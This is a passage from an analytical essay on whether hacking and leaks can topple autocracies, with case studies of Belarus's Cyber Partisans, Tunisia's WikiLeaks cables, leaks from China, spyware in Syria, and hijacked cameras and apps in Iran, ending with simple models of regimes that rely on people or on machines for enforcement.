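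The group also leaked 40,000 appeals that people had sent through the KGB's website over nine years. Some accounts describe the senders as 40,000 informers, but they would include anyone who wrote to the KGB through the site. Shemetovets claims only that the leak affected dozens of foreign agents.

The courts punished people they could connect with the leaks. In late 2021 the Supreme Court designated a network that included the Cyber Partisans as terrorist, and Belarus made it a crime to take part in the group or in BYPOL. Kirichenko reports that this followed the publication of leaked data on a businessman who had given the regime nine luxury cars shortly after gaining control of the country's tobacco industry. Police searched the home of Azarau's 68-year-old mother and visited people who phoned her.

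The harshest reprisals fell on people who had passed on officers' names. The Black Book of Belarus, a volunteer project, collected these names, and one of its managers, Artur Hajko, was an undercover policeman. According to Pozirk's *Investigative Committee says it identified scores of people who shared data*, he joined in autumn 2020 posing as a bank employee and had access to all the project's confidential information. The authorities have prosecuted at least 31 people over the project, and at least 21 were still in prison when Pozirk's *Belarus prosecutes more than 30 for exposing identities of security officers* appeared. Former police officers, former prosecutors, officials and bank employees are among them.

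These are the kind of people whose refusal could endanger Lukashenko. An exposure project that asks insiders for information gathers the regime's disloyal staff in one place, where a single infiltrator can find them. In the example of the ten officers, the project helped the ruler arrest A and B before anyone else saw them refuse.

### Lukashenko's position in late 2026

Lukashenko took a seventh term after a January 2025 election that shut out any real opposition. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that the police and prosecution chiefs appointed after August 2020 kept their posts in that year's government reshuffle. He has also recovered some standing abroad. Kommersant's *Лукашенко опроверг задержания граждан ради пополнения обменного фонда* reports that he has pardoned about 500 people since 2025, while the United States has eased sanctions on banks and companies,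 including the national airline. In one exchange in September 2026, Belarus freed 25 prisoners in return for the lifting of sanctions on two companies, according to Euronews' *Belarus releases 25 political prisoners after US envoy's visit* (2026).

Sanctions relief therefore freed political prisoners on a large scale, which the railway hackers had demanded without success, but it did not end the repression. About 888 political prisoners remained in autumn 2026, down from 1,300 a year earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Politische Gefangene in Belarus*. By December Washington had suspended its efforts to free another group, and the exiled opposition was quarrelling in public, as UA.News' *Belarusian opposition leader Tikhanovsky announced his divorce from his wife* (2026) describes.

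The Cyber Partisans are still active, but in 2026 Shemetovets said they were now concentrating on Russia and would return to Belarus once Russia no longer threatened the country's sovereignty (UNIAN, *Белорусские хакеры сменили главную цель*). In October the group claimed to have access to hundreds of systems in Russia and Belarus, which Antoniuk (2026) could not verify in *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network*. The group had already accepted in 2022 that hacking alone could not topple the regime and that it also needed people willing to protest in the streets.

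Six years of leaks embarrassed Lukashenko, helped investigators and made life harder for many of his officers, but did not visibly reduce his ability to make arrests. He didn't need to secure his computers well, because the people who used them kept working for him. The leaks may still matter later as evidence in trials, but those can't happen until the regime falls.

### The cables before Tunisia's uprising

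The Tunisian uprising is the most promising case of a leak helping to bring down a regime. On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, and the Tunisian activist site Nawaat put those about Tunisia online the same day. In them the American ambassador described a police state led by the ageing President Ben Ali, and a ruling family so corrupt that people compared it to a mafia. On 17 December a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in the town of Sidi Bouzid after officials confiscated his goods. Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, less than seven weeks after the first cables appeared.

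The cables could have mattered even though most Tunisians already knew about the corruption. When everyone has seen a document and knows that others have seen it, people can more easily drop the pretence of support that Kuran described. The cables also suggested that the US government thought little of Ben Ali, so officers could wonder whether his most powerful ally would stand by him. The government blocked sites that carried the cables, so it was evidently worried about them. Amnesty International counted the leak among the catalysts of the uprising in its 2011 annual report.

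Local causes explain Tunisia's uprising better than the WikiLeaks cables do. The protests began in the poor interior, among people angry about unemployment and their treatment by officials, and local trade unionists helped them to spread. In 2008, unrest over jobs in the mining region of Gafsa had lasted about six months without any leak. Accusations of greed against the president's wife and her family were not new either, since the government had banned a French book on the subject published in 2009. WikiLeaks also had cables on most of the world's autocracies. If embarrassing cables could bring down a ruler, several others should have fallen before Bouazizi's death set an example, but Egypt's uprising began only after Ben Ali had fled.

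The leak may have hastened the revolution or made some Tunisians bolder, but there is no good evidence that Ben Ali would have survived without it. His fall still depended on armed units that stopped protecting him. The cables came from US government files, through the American army analyst Chelsea Manning, so Ben Ali had no breach of Tunisia's enforcement system to repair. It was the US State Department that hardened its systems, by cutting the military's classified network off from its cable database.

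### Leaks from China

Leaks from China have revealed far more about a modern enforcement system than the cables did, so they are a better test of what a regime changes after exposure.

In May 2022 a group of news organizations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in two Xinjiang counties. The files included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, mostly Uyghurs, and instructions to shoot people who tried to escape from the camps. China's foreign ministry dismissed the files as a smear. In September 2025 more than 500 gigabytes of documents and code leaked from Geedge Networks and an associated research laboratory. Geedge has links to Fang Binxing, who helped create China's internet censorship system. The leak showed that the company had supplied censorship and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

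| Leak | Documented afterwards | Presumed, but not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party papers on the Xinjiang camps, November 2019 | Unnamed people in contact with local officials told the Associated Press that the region was deleting data, destroying documents and restricting access | That officials now write less down, or lost track of cases |
| Xinjiang Police Files, May 2022 | Germany refused investment guarantees to Volkswagen over Xinjiang days later; the UN Human Rights Council rejected a debate on the region that October, by 19 votes to 17 | That county police tightened security, or that the leak changed how they treat detainees |
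| Geedge, September 2025 | Outside researchers gained the code and the names of client governments | That the company rewrote its products, or that clients trust them less |

The Associated Press report is the clearest evidence of hardening, but it relies on unnamed sources. Other changes have explanations other than the leaks. Xinjiang's chairman announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but by then courts had sentenced many people to ordinary prisons. The Communist Party replaced Chen Quanguo, the official who built the camp system, in December 2021, five months before the police files appeared.

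Germany's decision shows that exposure can have consequences abroad, in this case for a company and for China's reputation, though it is unclear how much the files contributed to the decision. No public evidence suggests that the leak made police in Xinjiang less able to watch or detain people. Chinese police rarely have to answer to a parliament or free press, so damage to China's reputation has few ways to affect them.

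The Geedge leak might have a more practical effect, because several governments bought similar products from the company. Anyone who learns to get past the censorship in one country may be able to do so in others. But Geedge can also fix a flaw once for all its customers, and they can hold it responsible if it does not. The reports on what Geedge had sold came out with the leak, so they could not cover what its clients did next.

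### The costs of hardening

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, argued in a 2006 essay that leaks do the most damage indirectly. A secretive organization that fears leaks will restrict its internal communication, and will then think less clearly and adapt more slowly than its rivals. If he is right, hardening also harms the regime, and could harm it more than the exposure does.

Hardening most directly limits how much data officials can share. Suppose each person with access to a police database has a one in 10,000 chance each year of leaking it or having their login stolen. If 10,000 people have access, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 people it falls to about 10 per cent, but nine-tenths of the former users must now ask someone else to run their searches, and a police officer at a checkpoint may not have time.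 The loss is greatest for systems whose main value comes from combining the records of many agencies, including AI tools that look for patterns across those records.

Extra checks and repairs slow the work down. In Belarus, courts have to escort masked witnesses or connect them from other buildings, and the railway had to repair or replace damaged equipment. The delays inconvenience officials, but also defendants, travellers and relatives, whom the regime cares less about.

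A regime that hunts for traitors after an attack can do itself further damage. Shemetovets told The Record, in *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, that attacks on state services can trigger a "cleansing" as the regime searches for insiders, and that this "creates instability". James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, spent much of the 1960s looking for a Soviet spy he never found, and the search ruined careers and badly hampered the agency's work against the Soviet Union. Iran, too, has arrested many suspected collaborators since Israel penetrated its security services.

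The evidence of such a spiral in Belarus is thin. BYPOL reported a purge of KGB officers, but according to Charter 97's *Large Number Of Disloyal Employees Revealed Inside KGB*, they were purged for signing petitions for Lukashenko's rivals before the 2020 election, not for leaking data. The shortage of technicians is probably due more to the crackdown itself, since many left when police raided technology firms owned by the regime's opponents. OSW's *Focused on survival* cites tests of officials' fitness to serve and reports of police leaving for civilian jobs as signs that loyalty may be eroding. That inference is reasonable, but officers may also leave for better pay.

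Officers' distrust of the system is the hardest effect of an attack to measure. If officers think that hackers will publish whatever they type, they may leave out an informer's real name or keep their best information to themselves. The database would then become less useful while appearing intact, and the regime might not find out until it needed the information. Hacking could plausibly change behaviour inside a loyal force in this way, which resembles shirking, but no study of Belarus or China shows that this has happened on a large scale.

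Repeated attacks could seriously weaken a regime by forcing it to keep restricting access and suspecting its staff. This would be a form of the erosion strategy, which Maschmeyer thinks only the largest intelligence agencies could sustain. The Cyber Partisans' results support his view, but the group has lasted six years with a few dozen core members, which is evidence that smaller groups can persist. Shemetovets says AI now helps the group do more without recruiting.

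A further difficulty is that a ruler can often postpone hardening until his agencies can bear the disruption. The KGB had earlier considered dismissing the officers who signed those petitions, but put it off because it was short of staff and protests were continuing. The Interior Ministry issued an order in August 2020 on retaining its core staff, and BYPOL believes that the ministry stopped punishing most misconduct for the same reason. Recorded breaches of discipline fell by a quarter in the first nine months of the year. Lukashenko's agencies tolerated undisciplined officers and those of doubtful loyalty while crowds were in the streets, and began the purge when the danger had passed. The disruption from hardening therefore came mostly in quiet years, when there were no crowds to exploit it.

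## Hacking to cause defection: Syria in 2024 and Iran in 2026

Hackers might not need to disable a regime's machines for long if they could persuade its soldiers to stop obeying. A hijacked broadcast lasts minutes, but it could start a mutiny that ends the regime, much as one extra refusal among the ten officers leads the rest to refuse. Hacking would still complement defection, but it would also start it, which is the step oppositions find hardest.

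Syria and Iran are the best recent tests of whether hacking can cause defection. In 2024 unknown hackers spied on Syrian army officers through their phones, and the army collapsed that December. In Iran, hackers told soldiers to change sides, first during the mass protests of January 2026 and again on 28 February, during American and Israeli bombing. Very few are known to have done so.

### An app for Syrian officers

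In early summer 2024 a phone app began to circulate among officers in President Bashar al-Assad's army. According to New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army*, it posed as a scheme of the Syria Trust for Development, a charity that Assad's wife oversaw, and offered officers about $40 a month, when army pay was barely $20. Applicants entered their names, ranks and postings, down to the battalion. The app also gave its operators access to the phones' locations, calls, messages, photographs and cameras.

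The operators seem to have paid at least some of the money. Their Telegram channel announced in mid-July that 1,500 transfers had gone out that month, which would have cost about $60,000. The magazine thinks the number of compromised phones was probably in the thousands. But the operators had a reason to exaggerate the 1,500 figure, since a generous scheme attracts more applicants, and no recipient would talk to the magazine.

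A list of where each officer was stationed would show the front line and its gaps. The operators could also have used the data to locate weapons depots, measure the real strength of units, blackmail officers or send false orders. But the magazine cites no document or witness that ties the data to a particular attack, and it could not establish who ran the app. One connected web address appeared to be hosted in the United States, though this may have been a false trail. The rebels and several foreign intelligence services all had a motive.

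The best candidate for a visible effect is a firefight in the city of Hama on 6 December 2024. Two Syrian generals, Saleh al-Abdullah and Suhail al-Hassan, gave opposite orders, one to withdraw south and the other to advance north, and their men shot at each other for more than two hours. New Lines suggests that outsiders may have fed the generals contradictory instructions through compromised channels. New Lines Magazine's earlier article *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* describes what seems to be the same clash as a brief skirmish, and in it several officers and soldiers blame the defence minister for the conflicting orders. The two generals were also bitter rivals, because al-Abdullah had taken over the division that al-Hassan founded. Soldiers in Hama would not have been able to tell whether the conflicting orders came from sabotage or from this feud.

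### Why Assad's army stopped fighting

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive toward Aleppo, Syria's second city, on 27 November 2024. They took the city within three days and reached Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled. New Lines estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 rebels faced at least 60,000 government troops, most of whom offered only sporadic resistance.

Many soldiers had already left. More than 30,000 young men from Assad's own Alawite minority were evading conscription by the time he fell. A soldier in a Republican Guard brigade near the presidential palace told New Lines that the brigade had shrunk from about 1,000 men to fewer than half that by September, because men who went on leave never came back. One division on the Aleppo front shrank from over 30,000 troops to 11,000 within two months of getting a new commander. The army chief rejected a proposal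 to refill the ranks with an amnesty for deserters and draft evaders.

Poverty was the most obvious reason. The Syrian pound had fallen from 50 to the dollar in 2011 to 15,000 in 2023. Some officers sold their men's stale bread, and others bought solar panels and charged soldiers to use them. An officer in a front-line regiment recalled that his men often got half of their scheduled meals, and that those were half raw.

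The regime had survived earlier defections. Dagres (2026), in *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors*, notes that soldiers who defected early in the civil war formed the rebel Free Syrian Army, but could not topple Assad while Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah supported him. By late 2024 these allies had mostly gone. Hezbollah withdrew fighters after Israel escalated its attacks on Lebanon in September. Iranian officers began to evacuate their Aleppo headquarters on 20 November, and Russian advisers left the city on the day of the attack. New Lines reports that the Russian air force took no part in the counteroffensive, although news agencies reported Russian strikes on rebel-held areas in the first days.

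Spyware would have helped the rebels most by letting them surprise the army, but the army expected the attack. A senior officer who served in the Aleppo command told New Lines, on condition of anonymity, that his unit had confirmed intelligence of an offensive in November or December. The security agencies disagreed about where it would come, and for two months nobody sent reinforcements or built new defences. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who led the rebels and then the new government, also said the regime had known of the plan and failed to stop it. The app could have shown the rebels where the line was thin, but it was thin because men had deserted and their commanders had not replaced them.

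Once the first positions fell, the collapse spread from one unit to the next. Soldiers abandoned over 40 miles of front because of rumours of a much larger offensive. More than 6,000 troops waited at an air base east of Aleppo to form a new line, then scattered because their commander was missing. The soldier from the Republican Guard brigade went to bed after his shift on 8 December and woke to find his comrades gone and a rebel standing over him. The rebel drove him to Homs, gave him food and money, and told him to go home to his family.

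This was mass defection, mostly by desertion. The trigger was a military defeat that every soldier could see or hear about. The app praised the soldiers' sacrifices and presented the money as a patriotic reward, and nothing in it urged anyone to desert.

The spyware may well have made the offensive quicker or easier, but the evidence that it decided the outcome is weak. Even if units with infected phones collapsed first, it would be hard to show that the spyware was the cause, because an officer who could not feed his family on $20 a month had reason both to reveal where he was posted for $40 and to go home when the shooting started. The regime would have had a weakened army and absent allies even without the app, and it would probably have survived the winter if there had been no ground offensive, since it had lived with the desertions for years. The fall of the Syrian regime therefore belongs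 with the insurgencies.

### Iran in January 2026

Protests over Iran's failing economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called people on to the streets. The authorities shut down the internet and drastically intensified their crackdown.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, spoke of "several thousand" dead in mid-January and blamed the United States. A day later the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that relies on activists inside Iran, had counted at least 3,919 dead and expected the number to rise. The Associated Press could not confirm that count but noted that the agency had been accurate in earlier unrest. Dagres writes of tens of thousands of deaths. Even the lowest figure exceeds the toll of any other unrest in Iran in decades.

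Hackers broke into the state broadcaster's satellite signal on a Sunday night that month. According to The Independent's *Hackers target Iran's state TV to air footage supporting exiled crown prince*, several channels showed two clips of Pahlavi, then men in what looked like police uniforms, with a claim that others had laid down their weapons and sworn allegiance to the people. One caption asked the army and security forces not to point their weapons at the people. Pahlavi's campaign circulated the footage, but his office did not answer questions about who was responsible for the hack. The state broadcaster acknowledged only that an unknown source had briefly disrupted the signal in some areas.

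A similar claim, that colleagues had already changed sides, moved Tunisia's elite units in 2011. But the Tunisian commanders heard it from a fellow commander, while the Iranians heard it from an exile on a hijacked channel, without evidence. An Iranian policeman could check the claim by looking around his own barracks. The security forces had also killed thousands of people by then, so many of the men watching had already chosen a side.

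Earlier broadcasts like this had not destabilized the Islamic Republic. In 1986 the CIA supplied a transmitter that let Pahlavi's allies take over two Iranian channels for 11 minutes, according to a Washington Post report that year. In 2022 several channels showed the leaders of another exiled opposition group and a call for Khamenei's death.

The forces held together in January. Good Authority reported isolated accounts of soldiers who refused to fire, but no unit is known to have changed sides, and the regime appeared to have regained control by early February. Pahlavi said that more than 100,000 people in the security apparatus and ministries had registered as potential defectors through a code on an exile news site. Dagres knows of nobody who offered to vet them, so the number is impossible to judge. Registering is also much less risky than disobeying an order. In Belarus, some officials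 wrote sympathetic messages to the opposition but stayed in their jobs.

### The cameras

Israel killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli bombing campaign. Israel reportedly found him with the help of cameras that Iran had installed to control its own people. Tehran has tens of thousands of street cameras, which the authorities put up in response to waves of protest.

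Two news organizations reported the operation, both citing anonymous sources. JNS's *Israel 'hacked' Tehran's traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei's location* relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the operation said that Israel had been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. One camera overlooked where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. AI systems combined such footage with other data to work out the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and which officials they protected. On the morning of the strike, Israel also disrupted about ten mobile-phone masts near the compound so that calls to warn the guards would not get through. In the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (2026), an intelligence official and another person briefed on the operation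 described the cameras as one of several sources of intelligence. The two reports may not be independent, since some of the same people could have spoken to both organizations.

The cameras were also not enough. The CIA learned that Khamenei would attend a meeting that morning, and Israel brought the attack forward, killing him with about 30 bombs. Berman reports in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that the Americans had a human source. If so, somebody close to the leadership betrayed him.

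Iran had plenty of warning that its cameras could be hacked. An exile group published footage from inside Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and a year later another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras in the capital. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used the cameras to strike a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council during the 12-day war of June 2025, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September a senior member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said publicly that Israel controlled all the cameras at Tehran's intersections. Hindustan Times' *How Israel turned Iran's street cameras to track protests* partly blames sanctions for the weak security, because they left Iran dependent on old equipment and pirated software. The authorities may also have been unwilling to lose a policing tool in a city where they expected more protests.

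Israel reportedly had access to the cameras in January, when an outage might have helped people escape arrest, but no public report says that it shut them off. Israel used its access to kill leaders, while the cameras stayed on and the police could still use them. An attacker can rarely use cameras to find a leader and also disable them to protect a crowd, because finding the leader requires working cameras and an owner who suspects nothing.

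### The prayer app

As the first bombs fell on 28 February, the Muslim prayer-time app BadeSaba Calendar began sending its users political messages in Persian. According to Straight Arrow News' *'Lay down your weapons': Prayer app used by Iranians hacked*, users read at 9:52 a.m. that help had arrived. Ten minutes later a message promised amnesty to anyone who joined in defending the nation, and at 10:14 another called on the forces to lay down their weapons or join "the forces of liberation". The next day, the app gave rank-and-file Revolutionary Guards instructions for surrendering and told protesters where they could safely gather, according to an assessment by the security firm Flashpoint cited in Gerut (2026), *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies*.

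Hackers also replaced the content of several Iranian news sites. The front page of the state news agency IRNA carried a claim that the Guards and their paramilitary arm, the Basij, had suffered a crippling blow. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reports that attackers also repurposed television stations in the first hours.

Nobody claimed responsibility for hacking the app. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, attributed the hack to Israel, as LaPresse reported the same day. Five days after the event, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (2026) that a government was probably behind it, and that he could imagine either the United States or Israel having broken in beforehand and then deciding to use the access. *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026)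 estimates that the attackers needed weeks or months of access. If Israel was responsible, it avoided the timing problem that an opposition movement faces, because it both sent the messages and chose the day the war began.

It is not known how many soldiers saw the messages. Google's app store alone recorded more than 5 million downloads, and Olejnik gives a total of 37 million installations. But Iran's internet traffic fell to about 4 per cent of normal after the strikes, according to data from the monitoring group NetBlocks in Zee News' *'Help has arrived'; How Israel used a prayer app to urge defection*. The first messages probably reached more phones than the second day's surrender instructions, which mattered more to anyone who wanted to act. Many Guards must have had the app, but its users were also a difficult audience for calls to defect, because religious Iranians are the most likely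 to support the regime.

In a speech on the same day, President Donald Trump promised "total immunity" to Guards, soldiers and police who laid down their weapons, and certain death to the rest. Dagres points out that Washington never explained how to take up the offer. It named no country that would take defectors in, offered no money and gave no guarantee against prosecution. The CIA invited Iranians to make contact through social media, which they could not reach during the shutdown. The Syrian guard who woke up beside a rebel could surrender on the spot and be home by ten in the morning, but an Iranian guardsman who believed the messages on his phone had nobody to surrender to, because the attackers had no troops in his city.

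### Who defected

By mid-May Dagres had counted five high-level defections, none by anyone who commanded troops. Two diplomats, in Austria and Geneva, left their posts in January, after the killings but before the war and the prayer app. An Interior Ministry official and two more diplomats defected during the war.

American officials described much larger losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March that defections were beginning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of widespread desertions, and Trump claimed "a lot of military defections". These men had an interest in saying so, and the shutdown made their claims hard to check. There is some evidence of trouble at lower levels. Officers reportedly abandoned barracks, and others left missile and Basij units in Tehran. Amnesty International reported that the security forces were recruiting children as young as 12, and witnesses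 saw children at checkpoints, which may mean that adults had stayed away. But most of the reported reasons, such as unpaid salaries, neglect by commanders and worry about families under bombardment, had nothing to do with hacking. Dagres concludes that these departures did not change the course of the war.

The people whose refusal could have ended the regime did not visibly defect. In *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, Asadzade (2026) found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership in the first weeks. Later evidence of defections is also weak. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN IN CRISIS* relays an Israeli television report, based on one source inside Iran, that members of the Guards were leaving because they could not live on their pay. The claim is plausible because the economy was shrinking fast, but it is unverified and comes from Iran's opponent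 in the war.

Shirking is the form of defection that outsiders are least likely to see, especially during an internet shutdown, so we can't rule out that the messages had some effect. A policeman who read the app's promise of amnesty may have searched a little less thoroughly that week. But outsiders could see that the regime's forces held the streets.

### The succession and the Guards

Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. He has not appeared in public since. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies in July. Officials say he is in hiding for his safety and continues to govern. Atlantico's *L'Iran fonctionne désormais sans son guide suprême et voilà qui gouverne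 réellement* (2026) cites sources inside the regime who say he may be in a deep coma. Written directives still appear in his name, including a message on 26 November with instructions for the Basij to extend its reach in Iranian society (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026).

In the supreme leader's absence, six men make the main decisions together, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. Two are President Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, and the other four come from the armed forces or the Guards. A seventh man, Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief of the Guards, runs the Basij and largely controls security at home. Golkar (2026) argues in *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* that the Guards, once a state within the state, have nearly become the state itself.

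Events in Iran are better read as a change of leader within the same regime, with power shifting toward its most coercive part, than as the end of that regime. The Guards were already part of the ruling group under Khamenei, his son now holds his office, and the same bodies appointed him. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* notes that the Supreme National Security Council's decisions still need the leader's approval under the constitution. A clerical system run by generals could count as a new regime, but Iran is still an autocracy on either reading.

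The regime also adapted to the kind of attack that had killed its leader. After the war of June 2025, it had already lined up four layers of serving and retired officers to replace men Israel killed. By November 2026, its commanders had delegated enough authority for missile launches to continue if they died. Taeb's organization held nightly rallies in city squares and gave loyalists rifles and basic training. Taeb also oversaw nearly 700 executions during the year. Most of these measures protect the regime against assassination and crowds, and few involve computers.

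Khamenei's death made other rulers more careful too. In June, the Financial Times reported that Russia's security services had switched off a camera system that protects the country's leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026). The Kazakh newspaper Zhas Alash, summarizing the same report, adds that the services shut the system down temporarily while they checked it and tried to isolate it from the internet. An attack on one regime can therefore warn its allies while causing them only a few weeks of inconvenience.

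Iran's officials still worry about infiltration. *IRGC Commander Admits Deep Infiltration Across Iran's Regime* (Hamidi, 2026), published by an opposition outlet, reports that a commander of the Guards admitted in November that enemy intelligence had penetrated the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry. A few days later, according to Iranian state media, deputy commander Mostafa Izadi warned that Iran's enemies were using economic pressure and psychological warfare to undermine public confidence (Press TV, *IRGC deputy commander warns of US-led plot to fuel unrest*, 2026). Both statements would suit a regime that wants an excuse for purges, so they are poor evidence of how much damage the infiltration has done.

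### Why the forces stayed loyal

Iran's forces obeyed in January, when there was no war, and in March, when there was one. Wartime nationalism can't explain why they obeyed in January, so the most important reasons probably applied in both months.

The structure of the forces is one of them. The regular army's conscripts might be more open to appeals from outside, but the regime seldom uses them against crowds. It relies mainly on the Basij, whose members, as Good Authority notes, go through intense ideological training. In the hijacked January broadcast, Pahlavi told the soldiers that they were the national army of Iran, not the army of the Islamic Republic. Even if every conscript had agreed with him, the men shooting protesters belonged to another organization.

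Rank-and-file troops feared punishment by their own commanders. Dagres thinks that senior clerics and officials stayed because many of them had nowhere to go and because of ideological commitment. They also had the example of Iraq, where the American occupation removed members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs after 2003 and many officers joined the insurgency. Men who had fired on protesters in January had a further reason to fear a new government, like the Belarusian riot policeman who saw no way back. An anonymous promise of amnesty from the people bombing them was unlikely to reassure them.

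The January killings also meant that soldiers no longer faced crowds of protesters, the situation in which they most often defect. Kadivar (2026), in *Why the Iranian Regime Owns the Streets*, reports that the killings shattered the opposition's ability to organize and that the bombing made the streets dangerous. The American and Israeli plan had relied on unrest inside Iran, but no uprising came. Most of the soldiers and policemen whose refusals ended other regimes had been ordered to shoot at people in front of them, and they could refuse by doing nothing. In March 2026 there was no crowd, so a man who wanted to defect had to desert alone in wartime, which is treason.

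The war gave some of the regime's critics reasons to support the government. Strikes hit schools and hospitals as well as military targets, and Trump suggested that Iran's map might look different afterward, which alarmed people who remember that Russia took territory from Iran in the nineteenth century. Asadzade describes a young woman without a headscarf who attended a pro-government rally because she feared that Iran would be occupied or partitioned, even though security forces had once beaten her at a protest. When Trump threatened to destroy power plants, thousands of Iranians formed human chains around them, including a musician known for criticizing the regime. These are individual cases, and people in an autocracy have good reasons to say such things to reporters. But large pro-government rallies took place every day, and there were no sizable demonstrations against the government.

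The rallies may have influenced soldiers directly. A guardsman trying to guess which side will win looks at who holds the streets, and in March he saw his own side there every night. American intelligence also judged that the government was not at risk of collapse, according to a Reuters report that Dagres cites. If soldiers join the side they expect to win, the guardsmen had little reason to defect when the messages urged them to.

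The internet shutdown probably made less difference than these conditions. It kept many soldiers from reading the later messages and everyone from learning whether other units had responded, which matters a lot if soldiers decide whether to defect by watching one another. The shutdown also showed that a regime can cut off an appeal to its troops within hours, though at a heavy cost to the economy. But soldiers who received the first messages still obeyed, and so did those who saw the hijacked broadcast in January.

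### Separating the hacking from the war

None of these three episodes offers a clean test, because something else that could explain the result happened in each.

| | Syria, November–December 2024 | Iran, January 2026 | Iran, from 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Spyware on officers' phones | Hijacked state broadcast | Hacked cameras; hijacked app, news sites and television |
| Call on soldiers to defect | None in the app | Yes | Yes |
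| Crowds against the regime | Not decisive | Nationwide, until the killings | None of any size |
| Armed attack | Rebel ground offensive | None | Air strikes, no ground invasion |
| Response of the forces | Most stopped fighting | Nearly all obeyed | Nearly all obeyed; some desertion |
| Regime | Ended | Survived | Survived under a new leader |

The bombing, the killing of the leader and the hacking all began in Iran on the same morning, so if the Guards had mutinied, nobody could have said how much the app contributed. The war may also have discouraged defections that the messages would otherwise have caused, so we can learn little from the failure in March about what such messages could do in peacetime. January comes closer to a fair test, since there were crowds and no bombs, but the broadcast lasted only a few minutes and came after thousands of people had died. A longer broadcast, or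 one that reached the police before the first order to shoot, might do better.

Iran does count heavily against the stronger claim that hacking and killing a leader are together enough to bring down a regime. The attackers had years of access to the regime's cameras, killed its leader and many of its commanders, spoke directly to its soldiers on their phones and bombed the bases of its police and militias, but the regime did not fall. Few dissidents could do half as much. Olejnik observes that no regime has ever fallen to bombing and information operations alone.

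The attackers did not rely on hacking to weaken the regime's control of the streets. Israel reportedly had access to most of Tehran's traffic cameras, but when it wanted to create openings for protest, it bombed Basij posts and neighbourhood checkpoints. Israeli planners may have thought the men at the checkpoints mattered more than the cameras, or the cameras may just have been more useful for finding targets.

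The Guards have not faced a large crowd since January. The economy was 10 per cent smaller in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the American blockade had cut oil exports to about a sixth of their pre-war level by September, and the grievances that started the protests have grown. Golkar thinks Iran's future depends on whether the Guards remain cohesive. The journalist Emmanuel Razavi told Atlantico that the Guards are divided into factions that unite whenever the regime's survival is at stake. The factions stayed united under bombardment by a foreign enemy, but it is harder to know whether they would if the Guards went unpaid and had to shoot at crowds of people like their own families.

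## When enforcement depends on machines rather than people

Iran's rulers could tolerate hacked cameras because armed men held the streets for them. If machines had replaced most of those men, the regime would have been less vulnerable to a mutiny but more vulnerable to an outage.

Machine dependence is the share of a regime's enforcement capacity that it would lose if its technical systems stopped. Its human fallback is the police, soldiers and informers it could still use. The same attack on these systems can replace defection against one regime but only add to the effect of defection against another.

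### Two invented regimes

Suppose two regimes, A and B, each need 60 units of enforcement in quiet times and 100 during an uprising. Each has 120 units, which A gets mostly from people and B mostly from machines.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Units from people | 90 | 30 |
| Units from machines | 30 | 90 |
| Machine dependence | 25% | 75% |
| Units left if half the people defect | 75 | 105 |
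| Units left if all the machines stop | 90 | 30 |

In quiet times, both regimes can survive a mutiny by half their human enforcers. During an uprising, the same mutiny leaves A 25 units short, so only B survives. If all the machines stop in quiet times, A still has more than it needs, but B has only half of what it needs and falls.

An outage during an uprising would also leave A 10 units short, but the attack makes no difference to A until crowds have filled the streets, so it only complements an uprising. Against B, the attack substitutes for mass defection, because enforcement drops below the minimum while every policeman and soldier is still obeying orders. Somebody still has to notice the gap and take power before the machines work again.

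Each regime can lose 20 units in an uprising before it falls short. That is 22 per cent of A's people but 67 per cent of B's, so a mutiny must involve three times as large a share of the people to bring down B. However, B can lose only 22 per cent of its machines' output, compared with 67 per cent for A.

Nobody has measured a real regime in such units, and adding them up assumes that people and machines do the same work, which they often don't. A camera can pick a protester out of a crowd, but a policeman has to arrest him. If a city's police can make 20 arrests a day, cameras that identify 500 suspects a day still lead to 20 arrests, though perhaps of the 20 people the regime most wants to catch. Counting a machine's full capacity makes sense only where it does a whole job, as censorship software does when it deletes a post.

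### Machines that need operators

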